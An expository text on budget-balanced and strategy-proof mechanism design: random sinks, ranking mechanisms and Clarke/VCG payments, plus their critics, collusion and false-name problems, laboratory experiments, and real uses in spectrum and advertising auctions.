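Suppose agent 3 has the first of the two valuations and reports it. Then c leads b by exactly 100 among agents 2 and 3, which is not enough to make agent 1 irrelevant, so the sink is drawn. If ties go to a, agent 3's utility is 50, −50 or 50 depending on the draw, for an average of 16.7. If agent 3 reports the other valuation instead, c leads by 150, agent 1 becomes the sink, c wins and agent 3 gets 50. Nath and Sandholm describe the gain as coming from the opposite misreport, but under Clarke payments an agent with the second valuation gets 50 on average from either report. They also propose a version that draws a default sink before looking for an irrelevant agent among the rest, but it always leads to the same choice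 as the plain draw, so it loses just as much.

Mechanisms that use chance need not have a sink. For two agents and two options, a strategy-proof draw between sinks amounts to tossing a coin to decide who chooses, and it can lose almost M/2 on average. To see how much better other lotteries might do, Nath and Sandholm restricted each value to −M/2, 0 or M/2, which gives 81 profiles. They proved that every strategy-proof and balanced mechanism then has a total expected loss, not divided by n, of at least M/7 at some profile. This lower bound also holds for the full range of valuations, because the full range only adds profiles and ways to lie. When they repeated the calculation by computer with finer steps, the bound rose above M/5. They did not find a mechanism that reaches it, so the best possible loss for two agents lies between that bound and the loss from a coin toss.

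### Tests on films and jokes

The worst cases require unusual combinations of preferences. To test more ordinary ones, Nath and Sandholm simulated the random sink on two sets of ratings. One contained about 20 million ratings by 138,493 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation service. The other contained ratings by 24,983 users of Jester, a similar service for jokes. They drew random groups of 10 to 210 people and treated their ratings as valuations.

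The average loss was about a fifth of the two-option worst case for groups of 10, and close to a hundredth of it for groups of 210. For ten people, this is about 1 per cent of nM, or 0.4 of a star for the whole group on a scale from one to five stars. An unlucky draw caused a much larger loss. With the worst possible sink in each group, the loss was close to the theoretical limit for the average draw.

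The ratings are a poor measure of monetary losses. A scale that stops at five stars cannot show that one person would pay ten times as much as another to avoid a film, and such differences cause the largest losses. The users also had nothing to gain by misreporting, so the simulation tests the choices but not the incentives.

Missing ratings are a further problem, since the MovieLens users had rated only about half a per cent of all possible user-film pairs. Nath and Sandholm kept the items with at least ten ratings and filled each gap with a random draw from the other ratings of the same item. This removes any link between a person's tastes in different films and makes large groups resemble one another. One person's absence then rarely changes the choice, so the method probably understates the loss for groups whose members have strong and opposing tastes. The Jester data are less affected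 because each user had rated at least 36 of the 100 jokes.

### Sharing a single object

The theorem does not cover the allocation of one object by shares or lottery, and there a group can do far better than with a sink. Mishra and Sharma study "ranking mechanisms", in which the bidder with the k-th highest value receives a share πₖ of the object, or wins it with probability πₖ. Suitable payments make such a rule strategy-proof and balanced, with equal treatment of equal bidders, exactly when

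π₁ − (n − 1)π₂ + (n−1 choose 2)π₃ − … ± πₙ = 0.

Giving the whole object to the highest bidder fails this test because the sum is 1. The random sink passes, with π₁ = 1 − 1/n and π₂ = 1/n.

Among ranking mechanisms, the random sink has the largest possible π₁ for groups of up to eight. In larger groups it is better to spread a small probability over more bidders. The best rule gives the bidders ranked 2 to ℓ a probability of

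1/[(n−2 choose ℓ−1) + ℓ]

each and the rest to the highest bidder, where ℓ is the largest even number up to (n + 1)/2. For ten bidders, ℓ is 4, so the second, third and fourth each get 1/60 and the highest gets 95 per cent. The binomial coefficient grows exponentially with n, so the highest bidder's probability approaches 1 very quickly:

| Bidders | Best ranking mechanism | Random sink |
|---|---|---|
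| 9 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 12 | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| 17 | 99.9% | 94.1% |

A random sink would need 100 bidders to reach 99 per cent.

Suppose ten heirs bid for a painting, and the four highest bids are 100, 60, 30 and 30. Under the ranking mechanism, the highest bidder pays 53.5 for a 95 per cent chance of getting the painting. The second receives 2.5, the third and fourth receive 6 each, and the other six receive 6.5 each, so the payments sum to zero. The expected value of the allocation is 97, compared with 96 under a random sink. But if two heirs valued the painting at 100 and the others at nothing, the ranking mechanism would lose 3.3 on average, while the random sink would lose nothing.

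If the heirs cannot share the object, bidding honestly and taking part are optimal only before the lottery is drawn. The highest bidder has a 5 per cent chance of paying 53.5 and receiving nothing. This problem does not arise with a divisible resource such as computer time.

Any rule that may give an object to a lower bidder also invites resale. The highest bidder could buy it afterwards, and bidders who expect this may no longer bid honestly. Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *A simple budget-balanced mechanism*, therefore give the object to the highest bidder or to nobody. If the bids in descending order are b₁, b₂, b₃, …, the highest bidder wins with probability

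1 − (2/n)(1 − b₃/b₂)

and pays b₂ times that probability.

Each bidder also receives the same rebate as under Cavallo's mechanism. Withholding the object some of the time reduces the expected revenue by exactly the surplus those rebates would otherwise leave. For four owners who value an object at 10, 8, 6 and 4, the group withholds it one time in eight, losing an average of 1.25 in value, compared with 1 under Cavallo's mechanism and 0.5 with a random sink. Balancing the budget this way is therefore wasteful, and it works only if the group can resist using an object it has decided to withhold.

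### Two agents and one object

Mukherjee (2020), in *On group strategyproof and optimal object allocation*, studies a single object that must go to one of two agents, without lotteries or shares. Even in this case, no deterministic, strategy-proof and balanced mechanism satisfies both a mild form of continuity and agent sovereignty. Agent sovereignty requires that each agent can change who gets the object by changing their own report whenever the other agent reports a positive value.

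Strategy-proofness gives each agent a threshold that depends on the other's report. Let T₁(y) be the threshold that agent 1 must exceed to win when agent 2 reports y, and define T₂(x) in the same way. Mukherjee shows that under his conditions both thresholds are zero when the other agent reports zero, and rise steadily from there. The winner pays the threshold, and each agent also receives an amount, K₁(y) or K₂(x), that depends only on the other's report. If agent 1 wins, balance requires

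K₁(y) + K₂(x) = T₁(y).

When agent 2 reports zero, agent 1 wins with any positive report x and the threshold is zero, so K₂(x) must be the same for every positive x. By the same argument, K₁(y) is the same for every positive y. But then T₁(y) cannot rise with y, which is a contradiction.

Agent sovereignty is a stronger condition than the absence of a sink. Suppose agent 1 owns a bicycle and sells it to agent 2 at a fixed price of 50 if both agree. Each can block the sale, so neither is a dummy, and the payments balance. But if agent 2 values the bicycle at 30, agent 1 keeps it regardless of her own report, which violates sovereignty. In this narrower setting, a balanced mechanism need not ignore any agent completely, but in some cases one agent's report makes no difference.

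Lotteries add little to fixed prices if trade must be voluntary and the budget balanced, because every strategy-proof mechanism then amounts to drawing a fixed price at random. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) starts from this known result and constructs mechanisms that avoid a limitation of random prices by sometimes leaving a surplus. Allowing a surplus can therefore help in trade between two people, although it does not improve the rate in Nath and Sandholm's more general problem.

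### Finding the best mechanism by computer

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether an algorithm can quickly find the best mechanism for a fixed number of agents, such as two, given lists of the possible valuations and their probabilities. The mechanism must be deterministic, strategy-proof, balanced and voluntary, and the best one has the greatest expected total value. The algorithm is fast enough if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the lists.

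The answer is known for slight variations of the problem. If the mechanism may use lotteries, a computer can find the best one quickly by solving a linear program. If the budget need not balance and the money agents pay does not count as a loss, the designer can use a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. If there are no payments, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard even when only one agent reports, so there is probably no fast method.

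The sink theorem does not simplify the problem, because a finite list leaves gaps between the possible valuations. A balanced mechanism can then be efficient and ignore nobody. For example, two neighbours who each value a fence at either 1 or −1 might agree to build it only if both want it. In general, the computer must choose an option for every profile, and the payments make these choices depend on one another. With two agents, ten possible valuations each and three options, there are 100 profiles and 3¹⁰⁰ possible choice rules. Conitzer first prepared the question for a research programme in 2015, and it was still open in October 2026.

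## What happened when the mechanisms were tried (1976–2026)

The theorems assume that people work out what is best for them and that each acts alone. In 1976 economists began debating whether public bodies could rely on these assumptions, and others later tested them in laboratories.

### The 1976 proposal and its critics

Tideman and Tullock's *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976) recommended the Clarke mechanism for choosing policies, candidates and levels of public spending. Clarke's articles had made little impression on economists, and Tideman and Tullock blamed this partly on his difficult writing style.

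Tideman and Tullock wanted the surplus from Clarke payments to be "wasted or given to nonvoters", and they expected it to be tiny when a large population chooses an amount of spending. If the error in each voter's assigned share of the cost is about as large as the average share, the payments add up to roughly one voter's share. For the United States federal budget of the time, that was about $2,000, or a thousandth of a cent per person. Economists normally ignore the cost of reaching a decision, so they saw no reason to seek a complicated way to balance the budget. They also suggested that pairs of communities could exchange their surpluses. This would not affect incentives, because nobody's report would change the amount their own community received.

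Their estimate does not apply to yes-or-no choices such as the three neighbours' decision, where the surplus can be large compared with what is at stake.

Tideman and Tullock did not want to compensate the losers, because voters who expected compensation would exaggerate their losses. They recognised that a majority could then vote to replace somebody's house with a park if the others reported a gain greater than the owner's loss. To prevent this, they suggested a constitution that limits which proposals can go to a vote. It might allow a proposal to take property only if the owner receives reasonable compensation.

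The following year, Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, listed five problems. The mechanism usually wastes a surplus, can bankrupt some people, may be unstable over time, and is open to manipulation by individuals and by coalitions. Bankruptcy is a risk because people cannot always refuse to pay. Farmer 2, for example, owes 30 for an irrigation channel worth 20 to him, and he may not have 30. Individuals can manipulate the mechanism despite the proof that it is strategy-proof, because that proof assumes quasi-linear utility.

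Tideman and Tullock replied that none of these problems made the mechanism unacceptable. They added a sixth, which they considered more serious: a voter in a large population almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to work out what they want or to report it accurately. But every other way of voting has this problem too.

Groves and Ledyard had also outlined an alternative mechanism. Joseph Greenberg, Robert Mackay and Tideman objected that it gives people no dominant strategy, so they would have to find an equilibrium by adjusting to one another, a process that might be unstable or open to manipulation. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had shown the Clarke mechanism to be better than the alternatives, and they called for more theory and more experiments.

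### Agreeing to exaggerate

Coalitions are the easiest of these problems to demonstrate. When the three neighbours report honestly, B wins by 50 to 40, agent 2 pays 20 and agent 3 pays 10. If agents 2 and 3 instead agree to report 1,000 each for B, B would win by 1,000 to 40 even if one of them were absent. Neither agent therefore changes the choice, so neither pays, and together they save 30.

This does not harm agent 1, because B would have won anyway. But if A were worth 70 to agent 1, A would be the efficient choice, and with the same two reports B would still win and no one would pay. Agents 2 and 3 would gain 50 between them, agent 1 would lose the 20 it would have gained if everyone had reported honestly, and B would be worth 20 less to the group than A.

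The agreement between agents 2 and 3 is also easy to keep, because each agent's exaggeration removes the other's charge. If agent 3 reports 1,000, agent 2 gets B free of charge whether it reports 1,000, 30 or even 0 for B, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, makes a similar point about auctions. Suppose two bidders value an object at 100 and 90, and the one with the higher value offers the other a bribe to bid no more than 10. In a second-price auction, the briber still bids 100. If the other bidder breaks the agreement and bids 90, the briber wins anyway and withholds the bribe. In an auction where the winner pays his own bid, the briber has to bid about 10 to profit from the agreement, and the other bidder can then win the object by bidding 11.

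Tideman and Tullock calculated what a coalition can gain when voters choose an amount of spending. If N people all want more spending than they would pay for at their assigned prices, each can report a demand that includes the benefit to the other members. Each member's gain is then proportional to (N − 1)², so each member of a coalition of eleven gains 100 times as much as each member of a coalition of two. They nevertheless suspected that coalitions would distort the results less than under most voting methods, especially if people voted on several issues at once.

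### Zero revenue and false names

More problems appear when an auctioneer sells several objects and bidders can bid for packages. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, illustrate them with two spectrum licences. In a version with smaller numbers, the bidders have these values:

| | One object | Both objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 10 |

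The efficient allocation gives one object each to bidders 2 and 3, who value them at 10 apiece, for a total of 20. The other bidders would get a total value of 10 without bidder 2, and they get the same with bidder 2 present, so bidder 2 pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3. The seller therefore receives nothing for two objects that bidder 1 would have bought for 10. If bidder 3 had stayed away, bidders 1 and 2 would have tied, and the winner would have paid 10. An additional bidder can therefore reduce revenue. Ausubel and Milgrom consider the risk of low revenue a decisive objection to the mechanism in most practical applications.

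Bidders who should lose can exploit the same pricing rule. If bidders 2 and 3 each value an object at only 2.5, bidder 1 should now win both objects, since its value of 10 for the pair exceeds their combined 5. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 10, they win one object each and again pay nothing.

A single bidder can do this without a partner. Someone who values one object at 2.5 and the pair at 5 can enter under two names and bid 10 for one object under each. This bidder wins both objects and pays nothing, and the allocation is worth 5 less than if bidder 1 had won. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it only compares the reports an agent can make under one name. Rothkopf notes that an auctioneer can rule out such bids only by controlling who the bidders are and what contracts they have with one another.

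The mechanism can also discourage useful mergers. In the original example, bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing for objects worth 20 to them. If they merged before the auction, the merged firm would have to outbid bidder 1 and pay 10. They would therefore merge only if merging raised the objects' combined value to them by at least 10.

All these examples depend on bidder 1 wanting both objects or nothing. If bidder 1 instead valued each object at 5, the others could get 10 + 5 = 15 without bidder 2, so bidder 2 would pay 15 − 10 = 5. Bidder 3 would also pay 5, so the seller would receive 10. Ausubel and Milgrom report that none of these problems arises if the objects are substitutes for every bidder, which roughly means that a higher price for one object never makes a bidder want less of another. If even one bidder's preferences violate this condition, some values for the other bidders produce all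 the problems.

Some designers have responded by changing the payments. Goeree and Lien (2016) describe work in which designers start with institutional or political constraints and then study how close the auction can still come to making honest bidding optimal.

### When the best option is hard to find

A bidder for n objects may have a different value for each of 2ⁿ − 1 packages, which is more than a million packages when there are 20 objects. The auctioneer has to find the best allocation among all the bidders, then repeat the search with each winner left out to calculate the payments. This problem is NP-hard, but many cases are still manageable. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that package auctions of other kinds have been used to buy school milk in Chile and bus services in London. They conclude that complexity alone cannot explain why Vickrey's design is so rare.

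If the mechanism uses a fast method that usually finds a good allocation, instead of searching for the best one, honest reports may no longer be optimal. Suppose bidder 1 values two objects together at 10, bidder 2 values the first object at 8, and bidder 3 values the second at 8. The best allocation gives bidders 2 and 3 an object each, for a total value of 16. A simple method accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that is still possible, and so on. It gives both objects to bidder 1, for a total value of 10.

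If the auctioneer uses this method in the Clarke formula, bidder 2 can gain by reporting 11. The method then accepts bidder 2's bid first, rejects bidder 1's and accepts bidder 3's. Without bidder 2, the method would have given the others a value of 10, and now they get 8, so bidder 2 pays 2 for an object worth 8. Bidder 2 gains 6, which is also how much the lie raises the total value.

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that this problem is almost universal. They prove that if a package auction uses Groves payments, is strategy-proof, and does not always find the exact maximum, it must sometimes fail to give an object to the only bidder who wants it. The auctioneer can keep honesty optimal by restricting the possible allocations in advance and finding exactly the best one among those that remain. For example, the auctioneer could sell both objects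 as a single lot. Bidder 1 would then win, and the allocation would be worth 6 less than the best unrestricted allocation.

Nisan and Ronen propose a "second chance" mechanism, in which each bidder reports a valuation and may also suggest other inputs for the method to try. The mechanism keeps whichever allocation is worth most according to the reported valuations. Bidder 2 could report 8 and suggest trying 11, which would lead to the allocation worth 16. A bidder who knows of a useful lie can therefore submit it as a suggestion and has no reason to report it as a valuation. The mechanism is still not fully strategy-proof, because there may be useful lies that the bidder does not know about.

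### What bidders know and can afford

Several of Rothkopf's objections concern ordinary commercial conditions, and some apply even to a single-object auction. He once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. A bidder with such a limit who reports its true value may be committed to a price it cannot pay.

An honest bid also reveals information that others can use. Suppose a builder bids its true cost of $100 million for a project and is paid the next-lowest bid, $150 million. If the bids are public, banks, unions and subcontractors know that the builder has $50 million to spare. The builder might have done better to bid above its cost.

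Truthful bidding may also not be optimal when one auction follows another. Rothkopf borrows Adam Juda's example of a concrete mixer who needs a ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000. If there is one second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday, her best bid on Monday depends on the price she expects on Tuesday.

Honest bidders may stay away if they expect to lose. In one of Rothkopf's examples, bidder 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and bidder 2's anything from 5 to 10. If bidder 2 is honest, bidder 1 cannot win with a value below 5, so has no reason to bid if bidding takes any effort. If bidder 1 bids only with a value above 5, the winner does not change, but the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

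### Honest reports in the laboratory

These objections concern people who understand their interests. Experimenters have tested whether people do by telling subjects what a project is worth to them and paying them according to the result. Because the experimenters set these values, they can easily tell whether a subject reports honestly.

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple, direct tests of the Clarke mechanism. Few subjects reported their true values, and this failure was more costly than the experimenters had expected. They left open why subjects misreported, but no longer considered the mechanism worth pursuing for practical use.

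Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that the subjects could not see why honesty was best. In a yes-or-no decision, whatever the others report, some false report does as well as the truth. For example, when agents 2 and 3 report a total of 50 for B, agent 1 gets the same result from any report for A below 50. Mori and Kawagoe therefore varied how much their subjects learned about the payoffs. Some knew only the rules, some also gained experience with several valuations, and some received detailed tables of what they would earn. Experience with different valuations made the false reports less extreme, and the tables made honest reports much more common.

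Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared the Clarke mechanism with one that gives stronger incentives. They published the final version with Takehiko Yamato in 2006, and Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), describe the design. Eighty subjects took part, forty at a university in Tokyo in 1998 and forty at Purdue University in Indiana in 2003. Half of each group used the Clarke mechanism and half used the other. They played in pairs, changing partners every round, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, which produced 180 decisions for each mechanism. In each round, subjects picked a number from 1 to 25 using a payoff table, without being told the mechanism's rules.

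The table for the Clarke mechanism represented a project worth −6 to one member of the pair and 8 to the other. If the second member is honest, the first gets the same payoff from any report above −8. The other table represented a Groves mechanism for choosing the level of a public good. The members' preferred levels were 12 and 17, and each lost the square of the distance between the chosen level and their preferred one. Under the payments in this version, a subject who misreports their preferred level by d loses d²/2 whatever the other reports, so a subject who misreports by 4 always loses 8.

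The rates of honest reporting in these experiments, with figures for Mori and Kawagoe as given by Saijo and Yamato, were as follows:

| Experiment | Mechanism | Information | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Kawagoe | Clarke, yes or no | Rules only | Just under 20% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Clarke, yes or no | Rules and payoff tables | Nearly half |
| Saijo and colleagues | Clarke, yes or no | Payoff tables only | Both members in 50% of pairs |
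| Saijo and colleagues | Groves, choice of level | Payoff tables only | Both members in 81% of pairs |

The last two rows count only pairs in which both members made a choice that was optimal whatever the other member did. The share of individuals who made such a choice was therefore higher.

### Weak incentives, confusion or distrust

Better information clearly helps, so confusion is part of the problem. But even with payoff tables, about half of the reports in Mori and Kawagoe's experiment were false. Weak incentives seem to explain much of the remaining false reports. Subjects in both halves of the later experiment had the same kind of table and no rules to misunderstand, yet they did much better when every substantial lie reduced their payoff, even though that table gave each subject only one best choice and the Clarke table gave two. The best choice may also have been easier to find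 in that table, so the comparison does not completely separate the effect of incentives from that of confusion.

Subjects' choices under the Clarke mechanism fit this account. Of the 90 pairs in which at least one member did not choose a dominant strategy, 61 were in a Nash equilibrium, so neither member had a reason to correct a mistake.

Such mistakes can lead to a bad decision that nobody gains by correcting alone. Suppose a fence is worth 1 to each of two neighbours, but both report −5. The fence isn't built, and neither neighbour can change this without paying 5 for something worth 1. In the experiment, only one of the 180 pairs reached such an equilibrium. Another 29 pairs also failed to carry out the project but were not in equilibrium, so 30 pairs, or a sixth of the total, made the wrong decision.

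Healy found similar behaviour in an experiment where groups chose the level of a public good. Half of the decisions under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism were honest. Subjects behaved roughly as if they chose whatever would have been best against the average of the others' recent choices. People who learn this way will stop telling lies that cost them money, but they may keep telling harmless ones, which can become costly when the other members change their reports.

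Distrust cannot explain the errors in the experiment with payoff tables, because the tables fixed what every pair of choices would earn. Distrust may matter more in real auctions, where a seller can invent a bid to raise the price. Rothkopf cites a case of such cheating documented in Lucking-Reiley's history of second-price auctions.

In laboratory experiments from 1987 on, few bidders in second-price auctions bid exactly their value for the object. When the price rose step by step instead, they tended to drop out close to their values, although the best strategy is in effect the same. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder. In a rising auction, quitting at a price of 6 gives the bidder nothing, while staying in until the price reaches 10 cannot lead to a loss. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bid of 12 might win the object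 for nothing if all the rivals bid zero, while an honest bid of 10 might lose. The honest bid is still at least as good against any particular set of rival bids, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this. Li called procedures that do not require such comparisons "obviously strategy-proof".

Honest reporting also does not guarantee that a group will be better off than under a simpler method. Laboratory subjects who knew one another's payoffs earned more under voluntary contributions than under the Clarke mechanism, although how often they made the right decision did not differ significantly.

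### Real uses and who kept the money

Tideman tried the Clarke mechanism in student fraternities. *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, a critical account of the method, reports that it led to different decisions from ordinary voting about 10 per cent of the time. The better decisions raised the members' reported benefit by about 2.25 per cent, but the payments came to 3.04 per cent. Unless the members got some use from the money, ordinary voting would have left them slightly better off. The account also notes that Tideman could not have known whether members were colluding.

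New Zealand's government used second-price auctions to sell spectrum licences and kept the revenue. Rothkopf reports that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and that another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The licences still went to the highest bidders, so the low prices do not mean that the wrong firms won. But the published bids showed voters how much more the winners had been willing to pay, a gap that is hard for a government to defend.

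In 2007 Rothkopf knew of no commercial use of the general mechanism, as opposed to simple second-price auctions or sales of identical items at a single price. Lalley and Weyl likewise conclude in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical.

Online advertising is an important exception, where Facebook and Google have used Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Suppose a page has two advertising positions that attract 100 and 50 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. The efficient choice gives the better position to the first advertiser and the other to the second. Without the first advertiser, the others would get clicks worth 800 + 200 = 1,000 instead of 400, so the first pays 600, or 6 per click. Without the second, the others would get clicks worth 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 instead of 1,000, so the second pays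 200, or 4 per click. The platform keeps both payments, a total of 800.

This setting avoids several of the difficulties with packages. Each advertiser in the example wants only one position, so the positions are substitutes and the prices cannot collapse as they did with the two licences. The best allocation is also easy to find, because the platform only has to rank the advertisers. Since the platform supplies the positions, nobody expects it to return the advertisers' payments.

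Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, propose a more complex use of VCG mechanisms, between a retailer and its suppliers. The proposal builds on planning software, described in internal Amazon papers, that the retailer has already used to coordinate its own departments. The paper gives a worked example for outside suppliers but reports no results from using the design with them.

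In the example, a retailer needs 100 units of a product delivered to two warehouses. It would normally order 40 for one and 60 for the other, which suits the retailer but is expensive for the supplier. Sending 10 and 90 instead would cost less overall:

| | Retailer's usual order | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's cost | $220 | $250 |
| Supplier's cost | $610 | $460 |
| Total | $830 | $710 |

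For each possible plan, the retailer charges the supplier the extra cost that the plan causes the retailer. The supplier pays $30 for the joint plan, saves $150 and keeps the whole gain of $120. The supplier's report cannot change these prices, so its best strategy is to report honestly.

To get a share of the gain, the retailer can add a fixed "activity fee". With a fee of $50, the supplier pays $80 and gains $70, while the retailer gains $50. The fee does not change which of the new plans is best. But if it exceeds $120, the supplier will refuse and both will lose the gain. The retailer does not know this limit, because it depends on the supplier's private costs. Bergemann and colleagues suggest trying different fees over time to find a suitable one.

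The payments make honest reporting optimal only for the supplier. A retailer that reported an extra cost of $60 instead of $30 would collect another $30, just as it would from a higher fee. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism may be less credible when one of the participants also runs it.
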